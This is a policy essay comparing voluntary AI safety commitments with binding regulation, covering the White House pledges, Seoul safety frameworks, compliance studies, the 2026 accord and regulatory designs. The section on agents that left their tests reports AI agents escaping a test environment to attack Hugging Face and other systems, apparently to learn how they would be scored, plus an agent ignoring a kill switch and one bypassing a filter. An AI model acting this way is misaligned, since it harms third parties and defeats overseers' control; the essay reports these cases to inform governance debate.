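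The signatories promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the commitment on weights identifies insiders as a threat, and that American officials also feared theft by China. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on models' abilities and limits, research on harms to society, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

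At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry. Most of the companies that joined in September would have had to do little under that wording, and the White House changed it to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

Castro and Omaar (2023), in *Starting with Private Sector Commitments*, welcomed the White House's voluntary commitments with a standard argument for soft law, that people can create and refine such commitments much faster than statutes. They were right about the speed, since the White House announced the commitments less than three months after the May meeting. The commitments also outlasted Biden's later, binding executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody undid the commitments, as Wang,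 Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* However, a company has little reason to withdraw a promise if nobody checks whether it is keeping it.

Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that the promises had some legal force because the promised tests and reports would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) evidence for the kind of deception claim Marchant describes. But such a claim works only if a promise is specific enough to break. In the commitment on social harms, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and a company could claim to have done that by hiring one person. *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count*, also from Tech Policy Press, found the whole set of commitments vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement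 and timelines.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The commitments that twenty companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 dealt more directly with catastrophe. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarises them, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless reduced, and would explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks that put this into practice.

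A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for it. If a model reaches that level of ability, the company applies stronger safeguards, which may include tighter security for the model's weights and filters on its answers. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back. Holden Karnofsky, whose work Zhang and colleagues describe, calls these "if-then commitments". He argues that people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what a company should do if it arrives. That helps in a field where people cannot agree on the probability of disaster.

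Voluntary safety frameworks have sometimes led companies to take precautions before any harm occurred. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached its framework's threshold for helping users with weapons. Although no regulator required it to, Anthropic therefore launched the model with stronger protections against theft and against users trying to bypass its restrictions.

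A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but it cannot change a statute alone. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) calls the frameworks serious efforts with one structural limitation: each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to reveal. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

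### Checking the promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

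Companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest with 13. Results also varied widely from one promise to another.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
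| It reports which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It tests for all the kinds of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Few showed that they had done the work that matters most for catastrophic risk. The average score for the security of model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent matches its scores for individual companies.) The pattern resembles Responsible Care, in which chemical companies seem to have followed the codes that served their own interests.

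Some of the low scores have innocent explanations. A company that describes its defences in detail helps people trying to steal its model weights, and several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without disclosing it. But each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the other companies could have said more without much danger.

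Some of the high scores are misleading too. The commitment on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures had the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit in such cases because the commitment was too vague for them to tell what would count as failure.

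The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. This fits the argument that a small group with a shared reputation can police itself. It also fits the simpler explanation that rich companies with large safety teams publish more documents, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

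The scores also cannot show what the signatories would have done without the commitments. Almost every leading American developer signed the White House commitments, so researchers have few non-signatories for comparison. A company that had tested its models since before 2023 earned the same points as one that began testing because of its promise. The scores are therefore evidence about what companies disclose, but only weak evidence about whether soft law changed what they do.

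The Seoul commitments offer a clearer test, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty signatories had not, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai) and five others. Publishing a document is the least demanding of the Seoul commitments, and the eight have faced no penalty for failing to do it. However, the largest American developers did publish, so the frameworks cover much more than 60% of the world's most capable models. The companies without frameworks still matter more than their market share suggests if the risk is a weakest-link one, where a single developer's failure could cause the harm.

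### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after developing it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the framework, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's stated reason was collective action problems, in which a company that holds back alone loses out. This argument has some merit, because if careful developers pause, the risk from careless ones remains, and the developers trying hardest to be safe may lose their influence.

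METR's policy director took the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without "binary thresholds", which a model either crosses or doesn't, there could be a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises in small steps and no step is alarming enough to make anyone stop. The worry is reasonable, because a company under pressure can nearly always argue that its next model is only slightly more dangerous than its last.

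Both sides' arguments weaken the case for relying on unilateral promises. Anthropic argues that a single company cannot sensibly keep a promise to pause while its rivals continue, and METR's policy director argues that a valuable promise has been lost. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a very similar pledge, but no court or agency is responsible for deciding whether the new policy breaks that pledge.

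Anthropic's stated reason for changing its rule concerned its competitors, whose progress does not make an unsafe model safer. NIH, by contrast, relaxed its rules on gene splicing after learning that the danger was smaller than it had feared. An opponent of hard law could argue that Anthropic's framework was still working as soft law should, because the company had learned that a rule was unrealistic and changed it. That argument would be more convincing if Anthropic, like NIH, had learned that the danger was smaller.

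### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026 developers discovered that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. The most serious known case began in July, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

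Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its report on the incident. Anthropic then found break-ins in its own records that dated back to April. Some of the organisations that the two companies' models entered had never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

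More cases followed. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites Axios reporting that companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents. Many of these may have been trivial, and the figure is for investigations, not harms. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that virtually all the cases were discovered only after they had happened. He concludes that, by the companies' own accounts, the early-warning systems they had built over several years had failed.

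OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, so a company can disclose a great deal about its precautions and still lose control of its agents. The comparison is a little unfair to them because they build some of the most capable models and looked hard for incidents, while a company that has reported none may not have searched. The companies had promised in 2023 to test models for their ability to hack, and some of the break-ins occurred during such tests.

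### Restraint that no law required

The two companies' response is the best evidence in favour of voluntary control. They published accounts of the incidents, which embarrassed them and informed their rivals. The Associated Press reported that in late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Press accounts differ on the cause. *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, in Tom's Hardware, mentions an agent that had failed to respond to a "kill switch", while the Press Trust of India described one that had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Nautilus, OpenAI also announced in the same week as the accord that it would withhold its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

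A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales and lets its competitors catch up. The race models predict that developers will avoid such sacrifices, so OpenAI's decision is evidence against a purely pessimistic reading of them. Since January, California had required developers to report the most serious incidents, but no statute required OpenAI to stop training or shelve the model.

The law may still have influenced OpenAI. The company had reason to fear new legislation and lawsuits, and a legal nonprofit in California did sue it over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. Wildeford lists both pressures as reasons for companies to keep voluntary rules, and neither would exist without hard law.

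The pause also came after the damage. OpenAI had more than two months between the Hugging Face attack and the September incident to improve its controls, but the controls still failed. The company itself decided when to pause and will decide when to resume. Sanger contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which a government agency must approve. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models that will run in it.

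The American government has some power to intervene. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes how the administration used its authority over exports as a "kill switch" in a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The paper objects that this power is opaque and lets officials bypass statutes to pursue short-term aims. Export authority is a poor backstop for safety because it was designed to control who may receive a technology, and it is unclear whether officials could use it to halt a training run inside an American data centre. Developers also cannot know in advance what would lead officials to use it.

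Other regulators focused on the defences of potential victims. PYMNTS reports that bank supervisors had begun to respond to AI-driven hacking months earlier. The European Central Bank gave the largest euro-area banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves. This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It was possible because supervisors already had binding powers over banks, though they had none over the companies whose models might attack those banks.

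As far as the public knows, the incidents did limited damage, and no catastrophe has yet tested the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved fairly well after accidents that one victim had already made public or that were likely to become public. It is harder to say what a developer would do if it alone knew of a danger and could remove it only by giving up its lead.

### The White House accord

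On 29 September 2026, in the middle of these events, President Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains the four layers of control that it recommends for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, with attention to hacking, biological and chemical threats, and attempts to enter systems in unintended ways.
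2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no government agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not specify who the auditors should be or what they must test, and PYMNTS reports that companies need not publish the results. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the accord is low in obligation, precision and delegation.

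In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examined the accord's wording. The conditions that the committee negotiates for foreign investments must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has breached a statement of that kind. The official also found the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted by Nautilus, criticized it for letting companies define safety on their own terms and naming no consequences for a breach.

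The external audit is the accord's strongest feature. National Law Review argues that a rule prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete, but a rule requiring independent checks of a company's controls would not. Banks and public companies have long undergone such checks. Sanger believes the accord goes further here than the 2023 commitments because it would put outside experts inside the companies, where they could raise the alarm. Under the text, however, each company chooses its auditor and decides how much the auditor sees. The idea is based on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who are not hired by the operators they inspect.

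Trump also said that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". American nuclear reactor operators police each other in a similar way through INPO, backed by a regulator. The accord does not let AI developers inspect one another or see one another's audits. When OpenAI's auditor reports to OpenAI's board, OpenAI's competitors may learn nothing about the findings.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough and so followed them with an executive order. The accord similarly ends by saying that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations "over time". That would be the gradual hardening Marchant describes, though the accord has not yet committed anyone to it.

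### Two views of the companies' freedom

Londoño's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation. Londoño likes its flexibility and the companies' freedom to choose their auditors, and points out that the FTC could punish a company that broke its public promises. He also questions how long the arrangement will last and is uneasy about the government's role.

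Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to the freedom that Londoño values. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made the general point months earlier about another of the administration's AI policies in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he wrote that "power does not regulate itself" and called for democratic institutions to write the rules.

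Wheeler is open to standards that come from industry. At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight with them through common standards. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler advised the leaders to accept, on the conditions that governments and civil society help write the standards and that somebody be able to enforce them. He and Londoño could therefore agree on much of what an auditor should examine, but they disagree about who should choose the auditor and what should happen to a company that fails the audit.

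Londoño's point about the FTC is weaker for this accord than for the 2023 commitments. A company that published a specific promise to hire an auditor and then did not hire one might well have deceived the public, but if it says only that it believes it should have "robust" controls, very little in that statement could turn out to be false.

The accord became more definite on 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines for four central goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Reuters (2026) gives the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls into effect. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have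 an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The companies and the government added these dates in nine weeks, and Congress would have struggled to amend a statute that quickly. The deadlines also give outsiders something to check, whereas the September text gave them little. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The public may learn in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but it has no right under the accord to learn what the auditor found.

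## Whether binding rules would do better

A statute might also fail to control a danger that soft law has failed to control. Comparing a real voluntary code, including its broken promises, with an imaginary law that is well drafted and enforced unfairly favours the law. Real laws fail too, as Fukushima and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Opponents of binding rules warn that legislators will choose the wrong precautions, that too much caution will kill people, that dangerous work will move abroad, and that people who fear punishment will hide their mistakes.

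### Rules written in ignorance

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which could explode. Legislators regulating AI today could make the same kind of mistake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, disputing the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking and arguing that the future needs protection from the law.

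Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that a decision not to act also shapes a technology, so they do not conclude that legislators should wait. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) explains why waiting can become permanent. American agencies need substantial evidence to issue a rule, so they delay while a technology is new. By the time they have the evidence, the industry has consolidated and gained political influence, and can resist. E-cigarettes are one of Wansley's examples. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its tobacco rules to them in 2016, about nine years after they reached American shops, and by 2018 about one high school student in five was using them.

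Legislators who want to act early can choose among several kinds of rule. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* (2018), from a study of safety regulation in industries such as offshore oil and pipelines, criticizes the inconsistent labels used for them. The study sorts the rules into four types, which the table illustrates with invented rules for a reactor.

| Type of rule | What it controls | Example |
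|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A particular method | Install two backup generators |
| Performance-based | A particular result | Backup generators must start 999 times in 1,000 |
| Management-based | The firm's whole process for controlling risk | Work out how cooling could fail, and plan against it |
| General duty or liability | The overall result | Pay for any damage that an accident causes |

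Lack of knowledge weakens prescriptive rules the most, because whoever writes them must already know which methods work. Under management-based regulation, the firm must identify what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it, check whether they work, and correct any that fail. Officials or outside auditors can inspect the plan and the records. The usual argument for this approach, given by the National Academies, is that catastrophic risks can arise from combinations of conditions peculiar to one firm or site, which a regulator will not know about.

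In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based rules for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast to prescribe designs in advance. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. A law requiring such a review would not have had to mention darkness or pedestrians.

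There is some evidence that binding rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite research finding that toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan to prevent it, and that fewer people fell ill from food after the government required safety planning. But these harms are common enough to count. The National Academies point out that it is hard to tell whether a rule has reduced the risk of a catastrophe, and that there is little systematic research on which types of rule work where.

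In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and David Lazer concluded that the approach suits industries whose firms differ from one another and whose results are hard to monitor. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition but meets the first less well, because a handful of companies build rather similar models. A regulator might therefore be able to prescribe a few precautions for all of them, such as minimum security for model weights, and leave the rest to each company's plan. Coglianese and Crum accept such mixtures.

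The main weakness of management-based regulation is that a firm can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Crum therefore want audits, but an auditor has to understand what the firm submits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down on a signal from a single sensor, and the FAA's staff did not fully understand what the software could do. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

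### Letting experts set the standard

A legislature can also make a duty binding and let experts write the technical details. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Ten years later the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code. Many states made it compulsory, and engineers have kept revising it without needing a new statute each time.

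In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark object that delegating standards to industry lets private companies make decisions about values that the public should make, such as how much risk is acceptable. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.

A private regulator might win customers by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could revoke the licence of a regulator with a poor record, but if the danger is a catastrophe that has never happened, a lenient regulator and a strict one may have equally clean records for years.

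### Rules that come up for review or expire

Review dates require officials to re-examine a rule at set times, but not to change it. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticises the European Union's AI Act because the European Commission may decide whether new technology requires an amendment, and because even yearly reviews are slow for AI. In *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), Steven Wegener proposes that officials test the assumptions behind a rule at scheduled reviews. These reviews would not require officials to change the rule either, but they would make it easier to see when the reasons for it no longer hold.

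Binding rules can change quickly when politicians want them to, which weakens the claim that statutes are rigid. In July 2026, days before the first of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, the European Union postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). However, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw American pressure behind the plan to revise the Act, so the delay is a poor example of learning from evidence.

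Sunset clauses go further than review dates, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. From 2007, a federal programme required American plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to assess how terrorists might attack them and adopt a security plan that met government standards. Congress had set the programme to expire. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The programme lapsed, and the government lost its power under it to inspect about 3,200 sites.

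For an ordinary product, an outdated rule may do more harm than a few months without a rule. For a catastrophic risk, it is safer to keep the rule in force until officials have reviewed it and found that they can relax it. But a mistaken rule may then stay in force through neglect, which is what advocates of soft law fear.

### Regulators who can learn

None of these mechanisms works well if the regulator knows much less than the firms. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), by Ann Keller and colleagues, studied how American officials built expertise on gene therapy and self-driving vehicles. The officials used several strategies, some of which also helped people outside government understand the technology. This is encouraging, but the FDA has the advantage that it can refuse to let a company begin a gene therapy trial, so the company has to explain its work. Responsibility for self-driving vehicles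 is spread over many federal, state and local bodies. A regulator of frontier AI would probably learn faster if it could demand explanations than if it relied on what companies volunteered.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) presents an economic model of a company that learns about a risky technology as it develops it. Under a badly designed tax, the company may keep receiving mildly encouraging news and expand a little each time, and in the worst case the harm to society has no limit. A hard quota prevents this because the company can develop freely up to the limit but must stop there, however optimistic it is. If the regulator also learns, the best safeguard against the worst case is a hard quota that changes with the evidence. The model supports rules that are both binding and adjustable, but officials would still need the expertise to set the first quota.

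### Reactors and coal smoke

A rule can prevent the accidents it targets and still lead to deaths from other causes. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that strict rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that power companies burned coal instead. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using coal instead would kill about 200 people a year. For reactor accidents to kill as many people on average, the reactor would need, for example, a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that killed 20,000 people.

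Researchers have seen this substitution happen. In 1985, after inspections had become stricter following Three Mile Island, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down its nuclear plants over safety concerns. Edson Severnini (2017) found in *Nature Energy* that its coal plants replaced the lost electricity, that pollution rose around them, and that babies born in the most affected places weighed less. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year after Germany began closing its reactors in 2011. But the German government closed them as a policy choice, so this case is evidence of the harm from losing reactors, not that safety rules had made them unaffordable.

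It is much less certain that regulation stopped Americans from building reactors. Power companies stopped ordering them in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and placed no more orders for decades. Demand for electricity was then growing more slowly than the companies had expected. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020, *Joule*) found that safety requirements explained only part of the rise in construction costs and that falling construction-site productivity also mattered. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet its construction costs fell over time. In 2012, however, investigators there found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts.

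The harm also depends on what replaces the reactor. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman and colleagues, 2023) attributes about 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans to coal plants between 1999 and 2007, but about 1,600 in 2020, after many plants had closed or installed filters. Governments could have saved many of the earlier victims by regulating coal as strictly as reactors. The coal deaths are therefore evidence against combining strict rules for one hazard with lax rules for its substitute.

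Congress and the president have since tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2, directed the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and to reconsider its radiation standards. Both measures aim to make binding regulation faster and cheaper rather than replace it with voluntary standards. The reforms could also go too far. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, and a regulator that has lost its independence may approve a reactor it should have refused.

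The argument from coal is weaker for some other technologies. Patients would lose little from a ban on mirror bacteria, for example. A pandemic can also do more harm than a reactor. A laboratory with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic that killed 20 million people would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the coal plant. The calculation is of little use for an AI model that would speed up medical research, because delaying the model could lead to many deaths and nobody knows how many.

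### Work that moves abroad

In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022) that the air near American battery recycling plants became much cleaner. They also found that exports of used batteries to Mexico rose and the health of newborns near Mexican recycling plants got worse. Scientists can also move their work abroad, as Martin Cline did when he carried out his unapproved gene therapy in Israel and Italy.

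Lead mostly harms people near the plant, so Americans still gained from the stricter limit. They would gain much less from driving dangerous virus research abroad, because a pandemic that began there would soon reach them. So displacement is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks than for ordinary pollution. But soft law does not solve it, since foreign laboratories can ignore an American code of conduct even more easily than American laboratories can. A law can at least apply to everyone who sells in a country, wherever they work. The AI Act does this, and large developers would find it hard to give up the European market.

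A treaty could close more of the gap. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. Other treaties have done worse. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has signed the newer treaty prohibiting them. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety can only question one another's reports. The Paris Agreement on climate change has 194 parties, but only 57 had submitted their latest emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

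### How to leave a treaty on AI

A treaty that was hard to change could lock in a mistake more firmly than any statute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may leave a treaty only on the terms the treaty sets or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the country usually cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

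A government can also plead that circumstances have changed, but the conditions are strict. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. For AI, Finke thinks the most likely grounds would be that a country outside the agreement had gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

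Most arms treaties therefore allow members to withdraw. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences had no time limit, but either country could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States did so in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003, and other governments still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid. No country has formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, though the Soviet Union violated it while remaining a member. Finke warns that governments are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

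Finke imagines that the members of NATO and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies how its members would know that it had achieved its purpose. Several conditions for relaxing the cap are possible, and each has a drawback:

- A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it has no connection with whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race.
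- A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might refuse to be bound by its opinion.
- A period without serious AI incidents is easy to check, but it would reveal little about more powerful models, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately.

Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest large AI data centres have taken about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

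This plan deals well with the complaint that binding rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, but it gives up some safety. If the members could not agree on anything after five years, the cap would presumably lapse, as the American chemical security programme did. Finke also assumes that members could not switch off one another's computers, so a government that broke the agreement would mainly risk its reputation. The treaty would be legally binding, but in practice governments would face much the same pressure to comply as they would under a voluntary pledge.

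### Punishment and candour

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington, killing 92 people. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975 the FAA set up a national system for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA agreed not to use the reports as evidence, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots and others have since filed well over a million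 reports.

The FAA's first attempt supports the fear that enforcement leads people to hide their mistakes. But the solution was a change in the legal rules, and Denmark went further with a 2001 law that required air traffic controllers to report their errors, protected them from punishment if they did, and allowed fines if they did not. Peter Nørbjerg's *The creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) reports that the number of reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the new system. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but it gave investigators much more to learn from.

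Other high-hazard industries could use such reports even when nobody can turn them into precise rules. The National Academies advise regulators to work with companies to track near misses and other warning signs. The link between these signs and major accidents may be too weak for a regulator to set legal limits on them, but they can help it judge whether its rules are having any effect. Coglianese and Crum cite anonymous reporting in aviation as a precedent for AI. A private organisation already collects reports of AI incidents, and they suggest making such reporting mandatory and centralised.

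Aviation may be an unusually easy case. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and most of their errors are honest. An AI company that reported a dangerous flaw might have to withdraw a valuable product, and immunity from fines would not compensate it for that. A law for AI would therefore need to punish concealment severely and protect employees who report problems when their employer will not.

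A harder objection to binding rules is that people who obey them may stop thinking about safety for themselves. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for, and they were no more punctual after the fine ended. But the fine was small, and the parents had no professional standards for it to weaken. Strong norms and strict law can coexist, since American reactor operators kept a demanding system of peer review for decades under a regulator that could close their plants.

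### Adaptive rules and extreme risks

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener identify four features of new technologies that make them hard to regulate: people know little about them at first, they keep changing, they may have extreme outcomes, and people may react to the rules. Rowell and Wiener also treat regulation itself as having benefits and risks.

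Their default is adaptive regulation, in which officials plan from the start to gather evidence and update the rules. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) favours a similar approach for AI but warns that it may provide too little oversight. Companies may also struggle to plan if the rules keep changing, and every revision gives them another chance to lobby.

Rowell and Wiener expect some people to evade the rules or turn against them. A developer might, for example, train a model just below a legal threshold or move to another country. They therefore advise regulators to plan for coping with the harm as well as preventing it.

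They deal separately with extreme outcomes, good or bad. Regulators should first specify which extreme outcome concerns them and then consider strategies for it, such as working through detailed scenarios before anything like it has happened. But planning for scenarios doesn't restrict what anyone does, and regulators still have to decide how strict the first rule should be. Morone and Woodhouse's advice to start cautiously is compatible with adaptive regulation, and it matters most when the first serious failure could be the catastrophe.

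## Proposed tests for when rules should become binding

Officials who plan to update their rules as evidence comes in still have to decide when the first binding rule should take effect. Some people would bind developers now because the worst accident could be so severe. Others would pass a law now but delay its strict duties until a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. A third group would first improve the government's understanding of the technology and add strict rules only when officials see a need for them.

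### Binding rules from the start

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues that a model's dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model after its release, and that such models can spread quickly. It calls self-regulation an important first step but argues that governments would also have to set safety standards, find out what companies are building, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. This reasoning suggests that a rule should be made binding now if the worst plausible accident would be catastrophic and a rule made after the first warning would probably come too late.

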